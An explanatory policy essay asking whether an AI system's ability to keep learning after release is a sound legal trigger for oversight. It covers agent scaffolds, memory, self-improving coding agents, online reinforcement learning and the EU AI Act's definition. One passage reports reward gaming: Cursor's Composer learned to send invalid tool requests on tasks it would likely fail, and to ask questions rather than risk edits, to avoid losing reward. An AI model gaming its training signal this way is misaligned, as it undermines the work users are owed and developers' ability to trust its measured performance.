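# Whether learning ability is the right trigger for oversight of deployed AI

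## What is a trigger for oversight, and what makes a good one?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) give the companies that build and use AI systems duties such as testing a system before release, keeping records about it and reporting accidents. Legislatures don't want these duties to apply to all software, so each law needs a trigger, a property or event that decides when they apply. One candidate is whether a system keeps learning after release. The European Union's AI Act and the definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both include this property under the name "adaptiveness".

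Suppose an email company runs a spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users marked as junk that day, so the filter running on Friday differs from the one the company tested on Monday. A software firm uses a coding agent that takes an instruction such as "find out why the payments page is slow" and works through it alone, reading files and running commands on the firm's servers. The AI model inside the agent hasn't changed since its developer released it. An error by the filter can send a job offer to the junk folder, whereas an error by the agent can delete the customer database. A rule that required oversight only for systems that learn would cover the filter but, read literally, might not cover the agent.

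The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. An agent can gain abilities through saved notes or new tools while its model stays the same, and a careful firm can confine it to a test machine where it can do little damage. A spam filter on a hospital's mail might well deserve some scrutiny. Still, how much a system changes is a separate question from how much harm it can do, and a rule based on one may be a poor guide to the other.

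### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI rests on neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, until its answers improve. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When people later use the model, the weights determine its response to each input but normally don't change, and engineers call such weights frozen. The spam filter is unusual because its weights change every night.

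A model is one part of a working product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) classify the parts of a language-model product. They count the weights, the network's design and any small add-on sets of trained weights as part of the model. They place the developer's standing instructions and the databases the system searches outside it. Whether a content filter counts as part of the model depends on whether it has trained weights of its own.

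The coding agent needs ordinary software around its model, because a language model on its own only produces text. To run a command, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The software reads the request, runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the loop repeats until the task is done. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "scaffold" for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions and the code that routes requests. A tool is a function that the agent can call through the scaffold, such as a search engine, a command line or a payment service. Memory is a store outside the model where the scaffold saves notes to retrieve in later sessions.

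An agent, then, is a model with a scaffold and tools that pursues a goal over many steps. The field has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses a model's control over its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That wording is adequate for a research agenda but would be awkward in a statute, because a firm could take its product out of the category by having an employee click "approve".

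The distinction between model and system matters for any trigger because a law can apply to either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that testers can predict an agent's conduct from how its underlying model answers questions on its own. A model answering a questionnaire and the same model inside an agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with their surroundings and internal processing, so the answers predict the agent's conduct only if behaviour stays the same despite all four differences. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. But if the assumption is wrong, a regulator who examines only the model can misjudge the product.

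### What oversight consists of

Oversight as a legal burden is broader than the everyday sense of the word, which is often a person watching a machine. It includes testing before release, documentation of how the system works and what it is for, and human supervision in use, such as an engineer who must approve each command before a coding agent runs it. After release, it also includes monitoring, reports to an authority when something goes wrong, and reassessment when the system or its use has changed. Some of these duties suit the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, while others suit the deployer, who uses it under its own authority and sees what it does from day to day.

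These measures work at different moments and catch different failures, which is a reason to combine them. According to the sustainable-development institute IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering several approaches and highlights capability evaluations and incident reporting. The measures also differ in cost. A page of documentation for the spam filter costs almost nothing, while retesting after every nightly update would make the filter uneconomic. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests that agents that only execute a predefined workflow may need minimal oversight, while agents that act independently may need rigorous safety checks and monitoring. Asking only whether a system needs oversight is therefore usually too coarse, and a law has to settle which duties apply and when.

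### Three jobs for a trigger

An entry trigger determines whether a law applies to a system at all. In the AI Act, the entry trigger is Article 3(1)'s definition of "AI system", which the law firm CMS calls probably the most important term in the regulation. The definition's central test is whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI systems?* that this test remains vague when applied to real examples.

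A tier trigger determines how heavy the duties are for a system the law already covers. The AI Act, for example, singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, notes that Article 3(64) defines these by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure.

A re-assessment trigger is a condition for treating an earlier approval or evaluation as out of date. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Sun and colleagues note that if another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties.

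A property can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another. A vehicle's weight, for example, is a sensible way to decide which class of licence its driver needs, but it doesn't help decide when an ageing driver should have another eye test. Learning after release may have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It concerns change over time, which a re-assessment trigger has to detect, but it doesn't directly measure how much harm a system could do on its first day. Generality could fail at re-assessment because a system may handle the same thousand kinds of task as last year but have changed in every other way.

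A trigger can also be a property of the company that develops the system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The regulator would still have to decide which of a company's systems to examine closely, and after which changes to examine them again.

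### How to judge a legal definition

A legislature has to define whatever property it chooses in words that companies, regulators and courts can apply. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) derives six requirements for such definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice.

| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusiveness | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the law's purpose | Proportionality: a law should not go further than its objectives require |
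| No under-inclusiveness | The definition takes in the cases that the law ought to cover | Effectiveness: a law should achieve its aim |
| Precision | It is possible to tell clearly whether a given case falls inside | Legal certainty in the EU; the vagueness doctrine in the US |
| Understandability | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty in the EU; the vagueness doctrine in the US |
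| Practicability | Checking a case takes little effort and uses information that is normally at hand | Good legislative practice: it keeps the courts efficient |
| Flexibility | The definition survives technical progress | Good legislative practice: it spares the legislature constant updates |

Schuett does not claim that the list is complete, and it draws on the law of only two jurisdictions. Still, it shows why "artificial intelligence" makes a poor trigger. Many definitions of AI cover any system that achieves goals, including programs that play board games. The same definitions can exclude a driverless car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals, even though it is plainly dangerous. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined one hundred legal and policy definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and found that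 a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would make a sundial count as AI, presumably because a sundial also takes input from its surroundings and gives an output that people act on.

One objection is that courts handle imprecise words all the time. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is a very vague term, and that leaving its definition to judges only shifts the problem to them. This reply seems right, though it is weaker in countries where judges routinely develop definitions case by case, a difference in legal tradition that Schuett acknowledges.

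Schuett proposes that legislators define what they regulate by the sources of risk, such as how developers make a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. All three kinds of definition score well on precision, understandability and practicability in Schuett's admittedly subjective assessment. But each kind, used alone, misses some systems that should be covered, and only definitions by use avoid covering systems that shouldn't be. For example, a definition based on the ability to move physical objects would cover both an industrial robot and a vending machine, which hardly pose the same danger. Schuett therefore suggests combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that the police use and that developers built with a particular training method.

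The requirements also conflict. Testing whether a system could, in expert hands, help someone break into a power grid comes close to answering what a regulator wants to know, but it might take a specialist team several weeks. Counting the computation used in training is far easier, but the same amount of computation produces more ability each year. How easily a threshold can be updated depends on who may change it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment. In the United States, LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns of obstacles to rapid updating. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions" doctrine they expect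 clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight.

How much each requirement matters depends on what the trigger is for. An entry trigger can be somewhat over-inclusive if most of the systems it catches then face almost no duties. Under-inclusiveness is worse, because a system that the law doesn't cover can't be placed in a higher tier. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar layering, in which the definition sets the outer boundary and secondary rules sort systems by risk. A tier trigger has less room for error in either direction, because it could impose expensive duties on a harmless product or leave a dangerous one with too few. For re-assessment, an over-inclusive trigger means paying for new tests after trivial changes, such as a spam filter's nightly update, while an under-inclusive one means relying on an old approval after the system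 has changed so much that it is effectively a different one.

### Four candidate properties

Learning is a lasting change in a system's behaviour after release. It can come from updates to the model's weights during use, or from changes to the system's memory, instructions, tools or scaffold while the weights stay frozen. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform competently. Capability is what a system can do, and how well, when testers make a serious effort to bring out its best performance.

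These properties can change separately, although people often treat them as one idea of "advanced AI" and in many products they do rise together. If the firm requires an engineer to approve every command the coding agent runs, the agent's autonomy drops sharply, but it can still repair the same bugs. If the firm lifts that requirement and has the agent save notes on each repair for use in the next, the agent begins to learn, even though its weights stay frozen. Replacing the model with one that handles harder bugs in the same programming languages raises capability but leaves generality roughly unchanged. The spam filter learns every night and sorts mail without anyone's approval, yet it can do only one thing.

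Researchers who study AI agents make some of the same distinctions. Lassiter and Bent treat learning and autonomy as separate dimensions, each with its own methods of measurement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, and gives the example of an agent that handles the same request at five levels of user involvement while the model's capability stays constant. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations rate an agent's inherent technical capability, then make a separate decision about how much autonomy to allow it, which the rating informs but does not determine. A highly capable agent may therefore run under close supervision, and a regulator who looked only at its autonomy would take it for a modest system until someone gave it more autonomy.

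## Can a deployed system learn if its weights are frozen?

A system with frozen weights can learn, if learning means a lasting change in what the system does. Its behavior depends on its input as well as its weights. An agent's scaffold assembles that input at every step from instructions, notes and tool results, which can change from week to week.

Suppose the software firm gives its coding agent a memory file. On Monday an engineer asks the agent to speed up the payments page. The agent edits the code and runs the firm's tests, which all fail because nobody has started the local copy of the database they need. The agent treats the errors as faults in its own edits, rewrites the code four times and gives up. The engineer then types in the command that starts the database. Before the session closes, the scaffold prompts the model to write down anything that would help next time and saves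 its two-sentence note in the memory file. On Thursday a colleague asks the agent to fix the refunds page. The scaffold searches the file for relevant notes, finds Monday's and places it in the model's input above the request. This time the agent starts the database first, the tests run normally and the fix works.

Suppose a firm's agent makes a mistake on Monday but avoids it on Thursday because its memory now contains a note, while its weights stay the same. If w stands for the weights and x for the input, the model's output is f_w(x) on Monday and f_w(x′) on Thursday. Monday's input, x, contains the instructions and the task, while Thursday's input, x′, contains the instructions, a new task and the note. A checksum of the weights file, a short code used to detect changes to the file, would match on both days. But the agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its memory, and the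 memory has changed. Someone who tested the model alone would find no change, even though the firm's engineers would see that the agent no longer makes Monday's mistake.

### Five places to store a change

A lasting change can sit in the model's weights, its context window (the text it can take in at once), a memory bank, the scaffold or the tools. These places differ in who can make the change and how easily anyone can find and reverse it.

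| Where the change sits | What goes in | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Whether people can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New values for the numbers inside the model | The provider's training process, often with data from users | Until a later update overwrites it | Hardly: nobody can read a lesson off the numbers | Go back to an earlier saved copy, which loses every later lesson too |
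| Context window | Instructions, messages and tool results | The user, the scaffold and the model | Until the session ends or the scaffold trims the text | Yes, it is text | Start a new session |
| Memory bank | Notes, summaries and records of past sessions | The agent, a scheduled process or a person | Until someone deletes or rewrites the entry | Usually, since most banks hold text | Delete the entry |
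| Scaffold | Standing instructions, and code that calls the model and handles its output | Engineers; in some experiments, the agent | Until the next edit | Yes, for people who can read code | Restore the earlier version |
| Tools | New functions and connections to outside services | Engineers; some agents write their own | Until someone removes the tool or the service changes | The function's code, yes; an outside service, only in part | Disconnect the tool |

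The context window is a doubtful member of this list because most of its contents vanish when the session ends. It is included because some sessions run for a long time, and because an agent can carry written advice to itself from one task to the next. That advice can also get worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote all of its advice after each task on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. By step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the advice to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no advice.

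Memory banks are already a commercial feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and saved notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the notes. Anthropic announced it at a developer conference in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Customers can let the process change the memory automatically or review each change first. Dreaming also pools lessons across agents, so one agent's mistakes can change how other agents work later.

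The entry "usually" in the table needs qualification. Some research systems store memories as arrays of numbers that a model can use but a person can't read. And when a system stores fifty thousand notes in plain text, a person can read any one of them, but reading them all is impractical.

Engineers make most changes to the scaffold and tools, but agents can make them too. *Live-SWE-agent* is a coding agent that rewrites parts of its own scaffold mid-job, mostly by making itself new tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent to do so continuously while running. A new tool can also change a system more abruptly than a note in memory can. Once an engineer connects a coding agent to a firm's payment service, the agent can move money without any change to its model or memory.

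### What counts as learning

People disagree about whether all this counts as "learning". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights. Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. An assistant that recalls a user's name or looks up a document doesn't qualify, because its weights don't change. S&P Global (2026) similarly regards most so-called learning in deployed models as conditioning on the prompt, meaning that the model responds to different text.

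The Oxford post gives a practical reason for drawing the line there. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that training has spread through the weights.

A lesson stored in a note is easier to remove than one stored in weights, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. A provider that keeps old copies of the weights can quickly return to last week's copy, though it can't remove one lesson while keeping the others. Deleting a note doesn't repair the code that the agent wrote while following it, and the agent may have already copied the advice into other notes.

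Many people who build agents use "learning" more broadly, for any update that persists during deployment, whichever part of the agent stores it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code as having a "learning mechanism", although its model's weights never change.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify whether the model or the agent is supposed to have learned. On Thursday, the firm's agent had learned something, although its model had not. According to the Oxford post, a frozen CodeBot can't pick up a team's coding conventions and will repeat a mistake after a hundred corrections. That is true of a model on its own, but many agents can retain conventions and corrections in a file of notes.

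The broad sense of learning can include too much. If an engineer adds the database command to the standing instructions by hand, the agent improves exactly as it did through the saved note, and an ordinary software update may have the same effect. One could count only the changes that the system's own operation produces, but then it is unclear whether to count a correction that an engineer tells the agent to write down. It seems better to keep both senses and specify where the change is. Learning in the weights is hard to interpret and to reverse in part, while learning outside the weights is easier to trace but can change an agent's behavior just as much.

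### Products whose weights do change

Some widely used products learn through updates to their weights. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion provides feedback. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains Tab on this feedback with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward.

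In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further edits elsewhere in the file.

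The mathematics of the method is the reason for the frequent updates. To find out which way to move the weights θ, the company estimates

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model offers suggestion a when the user's code is in state s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training tries to raise. The average E runs over suggestions made by the current model. As soon as an update changes θ, the old suggestions belong to a different model and no longer give a sound estimate, so Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to collect fresh ones. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

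The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the rate rose almost entirely because the model left out suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but the company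 can repeat the cycle several times a day.

The training also produced unwanted behavior. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had sent an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, and the company changed the reward.

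Even so, neither product's model changes with every conversation. Each version of Composer is frozen from its release until the next version replaces it. Cursor collects feedback, trains, tests and releases, the same steps that the Oxford post lists for ordinary frozen models, but at shorter intervals. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant competes with Cursor, also built a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and improved it through several major releases in the months after launch. People start to say that a product learns somewhere between an update every few months and an update every two hours, but no technical fact determines where.

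A model can also change its weights while it reads. S&P Global reports on a research method from the chip maker NVIDIA, End-to-End Test-Time Training, in which a model keeps training on the text it is reading by predicting each next token. But if the operator discards the changed weights when the document ends, the system retains nothing it learned, and in that respect it learns less than a frozen model with a notes file.

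### Why weight updates remain rare

Cursor's models do one kind of work. For a general-purpose model, the main obstacle is that training on new material damages old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All of a network's skills share the same weights. A basic training step changes them according to

w ← w − η∇L_new(w),

where L_new measures the errors on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. Errors on old tasks appear nowhere in this formula, so nothing prevents the step from disturbing weights on which an old skill depends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the brain, in which the hippocampus can take in new memories without overwriting everything else. Language models have no equivalent part.

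One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, but someone must store the old examples and pay to train on them repeatedly. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case where this was impractical at Bosch, an engineering company that uses models to predict when machines will need maintenance. Over five years, its data came to cover 25 product configurations, and the machines produce too much sensor data for the company to store all of it and retrain each time. Methods designed to limit forgetting, combined with optimisation that allows for uncertainty, lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain retraining on new data or a separate model for each configuration.

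Forgetting is therefore manageable in some settings. Bosch has 25 configurations and can check the predictions on each. A general-purpose model has thousands of skills that people rely on, and testing them all after every update isn't feasible.

User feedback is also a poor training signal. Praise in a chat session currently has no effect on a model's weights, which Transformer describes as fortunate because hostile users could otherwise train a model to be racist. Updating the weights on user feedback might also weaken a model's safe behaviour.

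In January 2026 the Oxford post said that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models and was still some way off. Anthropic's dreaming feature, released four months later, avoids this problem by rewriting notes without changing the weights. This is commercially attractive because a note about one firm's database can't make the model worse at unrelated tasks such as French, and the provider can serve every customer with the same weights.

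### How much a frozen model can gain

Researchers were measuring the effect of such additions before agents became common. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for comparing them, the "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, and reaching that score without the technique would have taken a larger amount, C′. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

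"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It measures each technique's gain by how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The gain was above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for some. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests with no further training, although each answer then took about ten times as much computation. An agent scaffold gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming test and cost around 80 times as much to run.

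These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, and many are lower bounds. Some of the techniques also involve a little extra training, so the model isn't frozen throughout. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, needed additional training equal to about 0.1% of the original. Still, the review established from past results that a model's training doesn't settle what people can later do with it, which is a problem for laws that regulate models by how much computation was used to train them.

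Later experiments kept the weights fixed and changed everything else. The most informative is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a program in which coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds. The program started with a simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and an editing tool that could only show or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an agent from its archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed one improvement and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive with its test score.

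The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real problems from open-source Python projects. On a subset of these problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two simpler versions of the program did worse. In one, the agent that made the edits never improved, and gains tapered off early. In the other, each round built only on the latest version, so a bad edit held back everything after it.

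Jenny Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the evolved scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0% of 200 tasks in the crude original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. In the original scaffold it did no better than the older model had, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have seen no progress between the two models. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the improvement was much smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%, which suggests that how much a scaffold helps depends a good deal on the model inside it.

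Part of any such gain may come from fitting the test. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. So more than half of the improvement held up on the full benchmark, and some of it was luck or over-fitting to the 50 tasks. But the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. It scored 28.9%, about double the starting agent's score.

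SICA, the self-improving coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, works similarly. The best version so far edits the agent's code to produce the next version. Versions are ranked by a weighted score in which success on the tests counts for half, and cost and speed for a quarter each. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

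The score fluctuated, from 47% after round 9 to 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction, and picking the highest of sixteen scores overstates the improvement. But the last version solved 51%, so the overall rise is much too large for chance to explain. On a separate set of programming puzzles, the score rose only slightly, from 65% to 71%.

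Both of these agents rewrote their code, whereas Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) changes only text. One copy of a model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes them up as short entries for a playbook. Ordinary software adds these to the existing entries, and each entry has a count of how often it helped or did harm. Because no model rewrites the whole playbook, the sudden loss of detail in the AppWorld case can't happen in the same way.

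Qizheng Zhang and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, with frozen weights, in all three roles. On AppWorld, the plain agent averaged 42.4%. Adding solved examples to its input raised the average to 46.0%, while ACE raised accuracy by up to 17.1 points without an answer key, using only the results of running its code. Its average was level with that of the top agent on the public leaderboard, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one version of the experiment, the agent had to attempt each task before adding anything from it to the playbook, much as it would in real use.

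*ReasoningBank* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a memory of general strategies drawn from both failures and successes. The memory consistently improved performance and reduced repeated exploration. It worked better when the system made extra attempts at each task, since varied attempts provided more material to compare.

By 2026 there were enough such systems for a rough comparison. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) groups them by which part of the system changes. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified or a subset of it.

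| System | What changes | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own code | 17.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own code | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| HarnessFix | Scaffold | 45.3 | 57.3 | 12.0 |
| MemCoder | Memory | 68.4 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| SWE-Pruner | Context | 70.6 | 72.0 | 1.4 |
| Agent-RLVR | Model's weights | 9.4 | 22.4 | 13.0 |

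The systems differ in their models and in some cases their tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does suggest that gains depend heavily on the starting score. The two very large gains began below 21%, while the three systems that began near 70% gained between one and ten points. A rise from 17% to 53% therefore partly reflects how poor the first scaffold was. The only system in the table whose weights changed made a gain of ordinary size. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-improving agent that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Without a starting score for the same model, the scaffold's contribution can't be separated from the model's.

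Better models sometimes make these additions unnecessary, but they can also benefit more from them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its earlier models had struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when the scaffold supplied helpful tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. But in the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to a file of its own notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved the play of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models write better notes and make better use of them.

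### New abilities and hidden ones

A sceptic could say that in all these results the scaffold or the note only brought out an ability the model had from the start, which researchers call elicitation. A frozen model's weights already determine its response to every possible input, so on this view the right input could always have produced the right answer.

This is too broad as a general claim. A model will copy almost any text in its input if asked, but that doesn't show it could have written the text on its own. It is more useful to ask what the addition provided. Monday's note contained a fact about one firm's database that was not in the training data. A web browser lets a model take an action that it can't perform by producing text alone. An instruction to make five attempts and submit the best provides neither new information nor a new kind of action, and it helps only if the model can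 already solve the task some of the time.

To test whether a scaffold gave a model a new ability, evaluators can run the model without it on the same task many times. If the model succeeds in one run out of twenty, it already had the ability and the scaffold made it reliable. If it fails in a thousand runs, the scaffold probably added something new, although a prompt nobody thought of might still have worked.

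The Darwin Gödel Machine seems mostly to elicit abilities the underlying model already had. Its discoveries included a tool for editing single passages rather than whole files, and a routine for making several attempts and having a model choose among them. These changes remove obstacles and make success more likely, but they contain no knowledge about any particular bug. They also carried over to other models and a different benchmark, as general improvements in working method should. Human engineers had already built an open-source agent with a comparable score, so ordinary engineering could reach the same level. Jenny Zhang and colleagues think the underlying model limits what their program can achieve. They also think models have probably seen SWE-bench problems in training, in which case a better scaffold may partly help a model use solutions it has already seen.

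SICA's failures support the same conclusion, since better tools helped little where poor tools weren't holding the model back. Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found little improvement. The o3-mini model scored 87% and 79% on these by itself, while the whole agent, which used o3-mini for reasoning, averaged 76%. They suspect that the scaffold's crude aids to reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

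ACE is the best evidence that a system with frozen weights can learn something new. The same model filled all three roles, so the playbook couldn't have contained knowledge from a stronger one. The agent ran code in AppWorld and observed the results, and the playbook filled up with details of how AppWorld's applications behave. Some entries were surely general advice that a good prompt could have supplied from the start, but others recorded facts the agent could only learn by trying.

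The distinction affects what testing before release can find. With enough effort, testers can bring out a hidden ability by trying better scaffolds and allowing more attempts. But they can't find knowledge that the agent will pick up only where it is deployed, such as the command that starts one firm's database or, more worryingly, the layout of a company network it has spent a month exploring.

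## What do EU, OECD and US definitions say about learning?

None of the main EU, OECD and US definitions of AI requires a system to keep learning after release. The EU and OECD definitions describe such learning as optional. Under one US statute, learning from experience is enough to qualify a system as AI, but systems can also qualify in several other ways. Most other US definitions don't mention learning. Nearly all the broad definitions cover both a spam filter that retrains every night and a coding agent with frozen weights, mostly for the same reasons.

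### How the AI Act works

The AI Act covers AI systems and, separately, general-purpose AI models such as the large language models inside most agents. It bans a short list of practices, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and applies its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Classification therefore depends on use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk but lists only transparency duties under the Act for a coding agent, even though the two may run on the same model.

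The duties start at different times. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
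| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for it generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The amending regulation revised the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions for smaller companies, but it did not change the definition of an AI system. That definition has applied for almost two years, while the high-risk duties will not apply for at least another year.

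### Why "may" decides the EU definition

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system runs on machines, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

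*Recital 12* of the EU AI Act, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, ties adaptiveness to "self-learning capabilities". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) conclude from the word "may" in the Act's definition that a system can have such capabilities but doesn't need them to be an AI system. Autonomy, by contrast, is a necessary condition.

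Under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, adaptiveness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a product to count as an AI system. If two products differ only in that one keeps learning after release, either both are AI systems or neither is. Deleting the adaptiveness clause would therefore leave the definition's scope unchanged.

The autonomy condition narrows the definition only slightly. The Commission excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand, but a system that needs a person to type in the input still meets the condition if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The coding agent therefore meets it even when an engineer has to approve every command, because the agent composes the commands itself. The Commission expects providers to address higher levels of autonomy through their risk and oversight measures, and doesn't use them as a further test of whether something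 is AI.

The inference element excludes far more software. Learning does matter here, though mainly learning before release. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to how developers build a system, whether by machine learning or by encoding knowledge for the system to reason with. One of its examples is a spam filter that developers train on emails people have labelled as spam or not spam, and that then sorts new ones. Nothing in the example involves learning during use, so a filter that stopped training on its release date would qualify on the same grounds as one that retrains every night.

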